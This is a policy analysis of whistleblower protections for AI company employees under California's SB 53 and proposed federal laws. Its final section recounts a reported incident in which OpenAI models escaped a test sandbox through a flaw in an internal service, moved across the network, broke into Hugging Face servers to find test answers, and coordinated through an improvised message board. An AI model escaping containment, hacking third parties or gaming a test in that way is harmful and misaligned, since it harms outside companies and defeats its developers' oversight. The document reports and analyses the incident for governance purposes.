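A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, as long as it results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

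1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, and risks from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

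Some very serious dangers fall outside this definition. If a criminal directs a model to shut down the computers of a hundred hospitals, the second cause does not apply because a human is in charge of the cyberattack. If a model recommends fatal drug doses to hundreds of patients, one at a time, the deaths do not result from a single incident. A $2 billion theft by an uncontrolled model would be a catastrophic risk, but an employee who reported it might still not be protected. The law requires a report about danger to involve a danger to "public health or safety", which a theft that injures nobody may not pose.

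The number of victims is hard to estimate in advance. An employee may have good evidence that a model helps people make a poison without knowing whether an attack would kill 20 people or 200. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter reports, and contrasts the threshold with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that employees would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, not just that their concern is sincere.

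However, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a danger, so an employee whose sensible estimate turns out to be wrong should still be protected. No harm needs to have occurred either. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, whether the law protected warnings made before any harm, he replied, "I think it would be before or after." The text supports him, since a foreseeable risk is a risk of future harm.

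Wiener also said the protection for reporting dangers that don't violate any law was the first he knew of. It was new for section 1102.5 and for the AI industry, but the news site found that aviation, car and railway laws had long protected workers, including contractors, who report hazards even when no rule has been broken.

### Who may hear the report

A covered employee may make either kind of report to the Attorney General, to a "federal authority", to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Luskin asks whether the law means the state or federal Attorney General. It must mean the state one, because another part of the law requires the same official to report each year to the state legislature and the Governor. "Federal authority" is harder to interpret, and LawAI and Luskin both doubt that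 it clearly includes members of Congress.

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even when a danger is imminent, so it does not adopt the open letter's proposal that employees may go public after other channels fail. It also does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, although companies must send that office their incident reports. An employee may still report a violation to the office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. But an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may lose protection by telling this office instead of a listed one.

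Covered employees can reach the Attorney General through an existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), state officials must keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review. This protection does not clearly continue after that review. LawAI overlooks the hotline's rules when it says that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement.

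The public cannot obtain a covered employee's report through a records request. The Attorney General may pass it to the Governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not require the Attorney General to consider the employee's identity when passing on a report, but does require protecting it in the annual public figures.

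Work for the federal government may weaken these rights further. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. If a military contract forbade employees to show test results to state officials, the company could argue that the contract overrode the employees' right to go to the Attorney General. The exclusion of lawful federal activity could also rule out a warning about how an agency uses a model. Luskin objects that lawful federal activity can be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

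### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the transparency rules. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

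The bill's sponsors told the state Senate that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 now requires large developers to have such a process, and their managers cannot keep a report from the board indefinitely. But the law does not require the company to correct the danger or pass the report to the state. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which examined an early draft, recommended mandatory reporting to regulators so that companies could not hide risks their own staff had found.

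*More on SB 53*, a critical commentary written before the bill passed, objected to the quarterly reports for a different reason. It predicted that lawyers suing a company would use the reports to show that directors had known about a problem, and that companies would respond by producing defensive paperwork without improving safety. It proposed sending reports to a board committee and shielding summaries from most lawsuits. That might make directors' discussions more candid, but directors also have a reason to deal with a danger if they might later have to explain what they knew.

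Anonymity may be weak in practice. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, and the author may be easy to identify if only a few dozen people can use the channel. The law also does not specify who runs the channel. LawAI warns that employees may distrust one run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report.

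An employee can also use the channel properly and still lack protection, because using it requires only a good-faith (honest) belief, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Suppose an evaluator sincerely reports that a model is hiding its abilities, but a quick look at the logs would have shown that the test software was broken. If the company identifies and fires the evaluator, a court might find that the evaluator lacked reasonable cause and reject the retaliation claim.

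Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised signatories of the open letter without charge, would have preferred good faith as the standard for protection too. An engineer would then not have to judge the strength of the evidence as a lawyer might. LawAI is less worried about the reasonable cause standard, which it describes as generally favourable to whistleblowers and consistent with the rest of California law. A good-faith standard would help most when a model behaves in an unfamiliar way and nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable evidence. It would also make it harder for a company to discipline someone who reports carelessly.

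All frontier developers, not only large ones, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice in every workplace and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or give each covered employee a written notice once a year and have them acknowledge it. An individual notice would be useful evidence in a later dispute because it would suggest that the company considered the employee covered. The infrastructure staff and accountants who can report violations under section 1102.5 may never receive one.

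### If the company retaliates

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for a protected report, and from making or enforcing a rule or contract that prevents one. A confidentiality agreement therefore cannot stop a safety evaluator from giving test results to the Attorney General. But the law does not ban non-disparagement agreements in general, so a company could still try to forbid public criticism. It also does not mention cancelling equity, which OpenAI once threatened to do. Cancelling someone's shares because of a protected report would very probably be retaliation, but without an explicit ban, the employee would have to argue that it was.

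An employee who sues must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. For instance, if it fired an evaluator three weeks after a report and blamed poor work, it would need strong evidence, such as critical reviews from before the report. An employee who wins may also recover reasonable legal fees.

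The employee can ask a court for a temporary injunction, which could, for example, keep them in their job while the case continues. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. It must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

*More on SB 53* called this a "layoff shield", arguing that an employee who expected to lose their job could delay the dismissal for months by filing a weak claim. The low standard of proof and the rule on appeals give this objection some force. But the employee must still offer some reason to think the dismissal was punishment for a protected report, and a company may still dismiss people for unrelated conduct. LawAI also points out that similar injunctions, and the same shift in the burden of proof, were already available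 to California employees who reported violations of the law. SB 53 extended them to people who report dangers that break no law.

Luskin complains that the remedies are too vague. The law does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and sets no time limit for suing. It also does not stop companies from requiring arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. LawAI thinks a successful employee would be entitled to damages under existing California law, and SB 53's remedies are in addition to those in other state laws. Damages are therefore probably available, but the first employee to sue may have to pay to litigate the amount.

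The public penalties for retaliation are small. LawAI reports that the state Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. SB 53's better-known penalties of up to $1 million apply to violations of the transparency rules, not to retaliation.

### Three people who see the same misreported test

Suppose a large frontier developer tests whether its new model can help someone make a nerve agent that could kill hundreds of people. The model gives expert-level help in 30 of 100 attempts, but the company knowingly publishes a figure of 3. Three people see the real result: a safety evaluator, an infrastructure engineer who keeps the company's computers running, and a tester from an outside firm.

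Publishing the false number violates SB 53. In another version of the story, the company publishes the correct number and breaks no rule, but releases the model with safeguards that all three people know are easy to bypass.

| Who reports to the Attorney General | If the company published the false number | If the company broke no rule but the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected by section 1107.1(a)(2) of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, and by section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1107.1(a)(1), given reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk |
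| Infrastructure engineer | Protected by section 1102.5 | Probably not protected |
| Outside tester | Probably not protected against the AI company | Not protected |

The evaluator is clearly a covered employee and has the right to use the anonymous internal channel. The engineer probably isn't covered, unless the job includes keeping model weights secure. LawAI thinks section 1102.5 would protect any employee who used the internal channel to report a violation, but the company does not have to open the channel to everyone. The engineer could still report the false number to a manager and be protected.

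The outside tester is in the worst position. LawAI explains that section 1102.5 covers employees but not contractors. If the tester is an employee of a California testing firm, the section may stop that firm from punishing them, but it does not stop the AI company from ending the firm's contract. The federal trade secret immunity of 2016 would help the tester give the false result to a state official in confidence, because the tester suspects a violation, but it would not replace the lost work. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but relying on this is risky.

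A small change to the facts could remove the evaluator's protection under SB 53 too. If the company had misreported how often its model gives individual patients harmful medical advice, the false number would not be a statement about catastrophic risk. The evaluator would have to rely on section 1102.5 and identify another law the company had broken, such as one against deceiving customers.

### How the bill narrowed

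SB 53 followed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. When the state Senate's judiciary committee considered SB 53 in April 2025, the bill consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the committee had received no timely opposition. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the Governor's expert group had published its report.

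| | Draft of March 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Any employee of the developer | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Number of people at risk | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any cyberattack that causes enough harm | Only attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Violations | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Any violation of the transparency rules |
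| Who must have an internal channel | Every developer under the bill | Only developers with revenue above $500 million |

Some of these changes helped whistleblowers. The casualty threshold fell by half, and the transparency rules gave employees more violations to report. Other changes hurt whistleblowers, mainly by narrowing who could report a danger and which causes counted.

Most of the narrowing came in amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. They limited protection to covered employees, removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors, and added the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The Assembly's privacy committee wrote that the changes to the bill as a whole were meant "to address opposition concerns".

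The public record does not show who asked for each change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi defended the compromise, arguing that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill.

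TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group objected in a joint letter that California already had strong whistleblower laws, which were clear because they concerned illegal acts. The groups wrote that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so a standard based on danger would leave companies unsure what it covered. They kept these objections after the September amendments.

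They were right that a danger is harder to define than a violation, but a law limited to violations would have left out the reports the open letter's signatories most wanted to make. The trade secret argument is also weaker than it looks, because SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to competitors or the press, and exempts the reports from public records requests. As for the number of potential whistleblowers, the AI Whistleblower Initiative estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people were in a position to report the risks in the early draft.

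The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group that had backed an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower coverage was concerning. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, particularly regret that the law leaves out outside evaluators, who do not face the same conflicting incentives as a company's own staff. A confidentiality agreement can stop these evaluators from taking a concern to a regulator or even the company's board.

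### Can the state act on a report?

Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 wrongly puts the greatest burden on employees. A company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, but in their reading it does not have to report the details of a particular danger in a released model until harm has occurred. An employee who knows about the danger must therefore decide whether to risk their career by reporting it. Ganz and Koch hope that the Office of Emergency Services will shift some of this burden to companies by demanding detailed assessments from them. The enacted text gives the office no express power to demand these assessments, and it lets companies propose their own schedule for sending summaries of risks from internal use.

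The people who receive a report must also be able to understand it. Ganz and Koch cite an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried. Ganz and Koch also report that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimated that any new enforcement staff at the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That amount would pay for very few people able to check a frontier developer's tests.

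Expertise would not give officials the authority to act on every report. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for a penalty if it has lied about a risk. But if the company has told the truth about a dangerous model, LawAI writes, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction. A covered employee can therefore be fully protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, but the official who receives the report can do little except pass it on or draw the legislature's attention to it.

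Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and on their resources. Almost a year later, there is little basis for judging those agencies, because no lawsuit, enforcement action or guidance from the Attorney General on the whistleblower provisions appears to have become public by early December 2026. Employees may have reported confidentially or through internal channels without outsiders knowing. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated the law's implementation as a set of choices for California to make, with consequences for AI governance elsewhere.

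In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law's casualty and damage thresholds matter in such cases. Even though the model has escaped its developer's control, an employee who wanted to report the danger would still need reasonable cause to think that a similar escape could injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

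From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the covered employees' reports the office has reviewed. By that date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of a covered employee.

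## Federal proposals to protect AI whistleblowers

SB 53 protects only a small group of employees when they report a danger that is not illegal. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would protect such reports nationwide, for almost anyone a company pays to work with AI. Its sponsors later offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would protect people who report violations of federal AI law, but it would also override state laws such as SB 53 for three years. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, and bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress opens in January 2027.

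### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. The bill would prohibit employers from punishing someone for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. The technology must match or exceed the state of the art at the time of the lapse. If a security engineer found the weights of a company's newest model on a server that hundreds of people can open, the engineer could report it without showing that anyone had copied the weights. A similar report about a two-year-old model might not qualify, even if the model could still help an attacker.

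An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This covers most of what the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted to be able to report. Under the second definition, however, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has responded badly to a danger, not only that the danger exists. If an engineer discovers a dangerous ability and writes to a regulator the same day, the company can argue that it had no time to respond. The bill does not require employees to tell a manager first, but those who do would have a stronger case.

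In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin argues that the definition should also include a company's failure to follow its own safety procedures, and cites OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Under the bill as written, an employee who reported a skipped test would have to connect it to a substantial and specific danger or to a violation of federal law.

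The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Its definition of an employer includes almost any business that pays someone for work, with no minimum revenue or computing power. It could therefore protect a nurse who reports that hospital managers ignored evidence that their diagnostic AI was missing sepsis cases. The bill's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

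The bill would give contractors much more protection than SB 53 does, but its definition of an employer may leave some of them exposed. It clearly covers a self-employed tester whom an AI company pays directly. If an outside firm employs and pays the tester, the bill would stop that firm from dismissing the tester, but the AI company could argue that it is not the tester's employer and so may end the firm's contract.

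### Who may hear the report

Under the bill, a person could report misconduct internally to a supervisor or to a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or stop it. They could also go to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Intelligence employees have far fewer options under the urgent concern procedure, which leads only to the two intelligence committees. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

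S. 1792 protects a disclosure only if it is a "lawful act", which could leave an employee unprotected when the evidence is a trade secret. The 2016 federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to suspected violations of law. The bill counts a poor response to a danger as an "AI violation" but does not make it illegal. If an employee gave secret test results about a lawful danger to an official, the company could argue that the employee had broken trade secret law and so had not acted lawfully. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to every disclosure the bill protects.

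The bill does not set up an office to receive reports, or require anyone to investigate them or keep the sender's name confidential. The 1998 intelligence law had the opposite weakness, since it created a route to Congress but no specific protection against reprisal.

### What makes a danger substantial and specific

Congress used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which protected federal employees who disclosed dangers to public health or safety. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 kept it. S. 1792 would apply the standard to private companies and extend it to cover dangers to national security.

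The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, who told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. One of her warnings was about traffic accidents on a parkway with too few patrols. The Interior Department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most such cases, considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. The court ruled for Chambers in 2010, and the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to reinstate her the following year.

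The court also rejected a test, which the board had borrowed from mismanagement cases, that denied protection if reasonable people could disagree about the employee's claim. Rejecting this test would help AI employees too, because experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a company could otherwise defeat a claim just by finding a respected researcher who was less worried.

The three factors favour some AI warnings over others. An evaluator who finds in testing that a model about to be released gives expert help with a nerve agent can describe a serious harm that might occur soon. A researcher who believes the company's research plans could lead to an uncontrollable system in five years has a much weaker case, even if the belief is well founded. The open letter's signatories worried about both kinds of risk.

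Sayidali and colleagues argue that this standard is broader than SB 53's catastrophic risk threshold because courts have never required a catastrophe to meet it. They apply it to the OpenAI model that escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen the escape and reasonably considered it a substantial and specific danger could have told a government agency without having to estimate the number of victims.

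The trade groups that opposed SB 53 complained that companies would be unsure what a standard based on danger covered. That complaint is stronger against S. 1792, which sets no minimum number of victims and applies to far more employers. But federal agencies have worked with the standard for decades, and the court decisions give companies some guidance. The main uncertainty is how judges would apply the standard to AI systems whose abilities even their developers do not fully understand.

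### From dismissal to federal court

Employees who faced retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill uses the procedure and burdens of proof from a 2000 aviation safety law, and those burdens are much like the ones in SB 53.

The aviation law gives employees 90 days to complain. Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator on 1 March, and the evaluator complains on 30 May, the last possible day. If the department has made no final decision by 26 November, 180 days after the complaint, the evaluator can sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the evaluator caused the delay in bad faith. At that point, an intelligence employee whose case took the maximum time at each stage would still be waiting for an external review panel.

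The 90-day limit is easy to overlook because the bill allows lawsuits up to six years after the reprisal, or three years after the employee learned the important facts. But the employee must complain to the department before suing, so someone who misses the 90-day deadline may never be able to sue. If the department rejects the complaint within 180 days, the employee also loses the chance of a jury trial, but can ask a federal appeals court to review the decision under the aviation procedure.

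An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Someone who earned $250,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $750,000 in double back pay, before interest. The department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. The intelligence agencies' external review panels cannot order any of these remedies.

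No contract could take away these rights, and a company could not force an employee into arbitration before the employee sought relief. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting. Luskin notes that Congress has usually created rewards only when it has also passed broad standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor of S. 1792, offered the protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. Congress passes this act every year, so lawmakers often try to attach unrelated proposals to it. The amendment was also a way around the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, where S. 1792 had been for more than a year.

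Sayidali and colleagues describe the two texts as nearly identical. They say the amendment strengthens the bill by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but S. 1792 as introduced already covers contractors and provides reinstatement and double back pay. The important difference is therefore which law would contain the protections.

*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's separate proposal for the House defence bill. It would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents within the Defense Department, with provisions for protected disclosures, though the details were vague. The programme might help someone who noticed a military AI system misidentifying targets, but it would do little for an employee worried about a company's commercial model.

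### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to invite comments before its formal introduction. The draft would turn much of the approach in SB 53 into federal law. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire licensed auditors, and report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

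According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the whistleblower protections in Section 113 would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees or independent contractors for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law". The remedies match those in S. 1792, but the summary does not mention dangers that break no law.

| | SB 53 | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act, as summarised |
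|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees and independent contractors |
| Reports of danger where no law is broken | Protected if the risk is catastrophic | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific and the company responds badly | Not mentioned |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required for large frontier developers | Not required | Not required |
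| Back pay | Not specified | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |

The draft would nevertheless give employees more violations to report. If a company's framework promised outside tests for biological weapons risks, skipping them would break federal law. The draft would fill the gap Luskin identified in S. 1792, at least for large developers and the procedures in their published frameworks.

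The incident rules would also differ from California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, so an employee could report that the company had concealed a near miss. But unlike SB 53, the draft does not include models that deceive their developers to evade controls or monitoring. A company that hid such deception from the government would break California's rules but might not break the federal ones.

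### What the override would do to SB 53

Section 121 would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This preemption would end after three years and would not affect general laws or laws about how people use AI after its release.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and lists other California laws that the draft would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no distinction between federalizing and preempting in the draft itself. Under either term, the draft would probably prevent California from enforcing most of SB 53.

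It is less certain whether the federal override would cover SB 53's whistleblower rules. An employee could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development. Trahan's office also promises to preserve labour and workplace protections that apply generally, but SB 53's apply only to frontier developers. In the same document, the office lists whistleblower protection among the standards that "belong" at the federal level. A company would therefore have a strong argument that the override covers SB 53's rules.

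If the company was right, a safety evaluator who wanted to report a dangerous model would lose protection whenever their employer had broken no law. Protection for such reports is the main right that SB 53 added. Companies would also no longer have to provide an anonymous internal channel or tell covered employees about their rights. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft contains no equivalent of either requirement.

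Contractors would be better off, because SB 53 does not cover them. Employees outside the safety team would also gain federal remedies when they reported violations. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which also covers reports of federal violations, would very probably remain in force as a general employment law. An accountant in San Francisco who reported a skipped safety test could therefore rely on both state and federal law, while the evaluator with evidence of a danger that breaks no law might not be protected by either.

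The override does not repeal SB 53, so California could presumably enforce the law again after three years unless Congress extended the override. That would do little to help an evaluator a company fired in the second year. Passing S. 1792 alongside the draft would solve most of this problem, because the override applies only to state laws. Congress could also write the danger standard into section 113, or exempt state whistleblower protections from section 121.

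### Three gaps in the federal proposals

Sayidali and colleagues support all three proposals, though they have more reservations about the Great American AI Act. They also identify three pressures on employees that none of the proposals fully addresses.

The proposals would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who made a protected report, but would not forbid companies to write such agreements. The agreements could still deter employees, as specialists told GAO. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to make the agreement itself a violation, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does for agreements that restrict reports about securities. Companies would then have a reason to remove the clause before anyone needed to make a report. This would probably help more people than stronger remedies, because a remedy can reassure only employees who know about it.

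Unpaid outside testers would also have no protection. Some academics and independent researchers look for flaws in AI models without payment, often through accounts the company controls. S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays for work, so it would not stop a company from closing the account of a researcher who had reported a flaw to a regulator. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company may cut off people who break its terms of service, but worry that it may use the same terms against someone whose findings are inconvenient. A law could address this by protecting access the company had already granted, without giving every researcher a right to access.

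The third problem is whether the bill protects employees' equity. S. 1792 forbids an employer to discriminate "in any other manner" in the conditions of employment or "post-employment". A court could easily apply those words to a company that cancelled a former employee's shares after they made a report. Excluding the person from a share sale is a harder case, because the company may have other reasons for choosing who takes part. Sayidali and colleagues also fear that a court might consider the value of shares in a private company too speculative to compensate.

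If the evaluator who won $750,000 in double back pay had also lost $2 million in vested shares, the award would leave most of the loss uncovered unless the court also restored the shares or ordered separate compensation for them. The bill would allow either remedy, but the evaluator might spend years arguing about it. Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence that names cancelling equity as a form of retaliation. They propose no specific rule about exclusion from share sales, although they describe these sales as a source of the companies' power.

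### Support and objections

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the committee responsible for S. 1792 in support of the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. They included the National Whistleblower Center, Encode AI and the Signals Network. The groups argued that many past disclosures from the technology industry concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

The public dispute over the Great American AI Act has mostly been over its override of state laws. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors acknowledged the states' serious work on safety and whistleblower protection but argued that AI risks cross state lines. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the override would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn minimum protections into a maximum.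 His group had signed the letter supporting S. 1792. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Critics also objected to more than the override. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats considered the draft inadequate. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that some in the industry opposed the draft and that many observers thought it unlikely to get through committee or the House.

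### Where the proposals stand

The U.S. Senate referred S. 1792 to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on 15 May 2025. The committee appears not to have voted on it by early December 2026.

The defence bill has advanced further, but the whistleblower amendment may not have advanced with it. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (POGO, 2026). The Senate then failed, on a vote of 50 to 46, to bring its own committee's version to the floor, where senators could have voted on amendments. POGO expected that negotiators might work from the committee's text instead. They could still add the Grassley-Coons language to the final bill, but there would have been no floor vote to show how many senators supported it.

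In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. No final version containing the AI whistleblower protections appears to have become public by early December.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft Great American AI Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists its main requirements as model documentation, risk management, independent audits and incident reports, and does not mention whistleblower protections. The bill also aims to replace differing state rules with national standards. If it overrode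 SB 53 without adding its own employee protections, many employees would be worse off than they are now.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who co-wrote the June draft, wanted a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The escape of OpenAI's model prompted his request. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

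If Congress does not act before January, the sponsors of S. 1792 and the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce them, and the committee process will start over. The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, so its sponsors can revise and introduce it at any time. Congress needs to pass a defence bill each year, so if negotiators leave the whistleblower amendment out of this year's final text, Grassley and Coons can offer it again for the next one.

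## Does the intelligence model fit AI companies?

SB 53 and S. 1792 protect employees who warn about certain dangers, but they give the people who receive a warning little power to act on it. Intelligence law sends secrets to a short list of officials who can keep them and who have authority over the agencies. Someone who wanted AI companies to follow the same model could argue as follows:

1. AI companies hold some information that should stay secret.
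2. Their employees see dangers before outsiders do.
3. An official who hears a warning in confidence can stand in for the public.
4. That official is independent of the company, understands the evidence and can get the danger corrected.
5. If the company punishes the employee, a court or agency can repair the harm.

The conclusion would be that employees should take their warnings to this official, and that the law should protect them only if they do. It is easier to show that employees need a confidential official channel than that they need no other. Such a channel can be worth having even if it sometimes fails, but if the law protects no other channel, an employee whose warning leads to no action must either stay silent or risk reprisal.

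### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the sandbox had one link to the outside, an internal service that fetched software from public repositories. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

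OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

The company's technical report, published in August, describes earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw models in testing reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents (models working on their own) that were using an improvised message board to move around the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had also been warned that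 its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. None of these accounts mentions an employee taking the concern outside the company.

### Which information needs to stay secret

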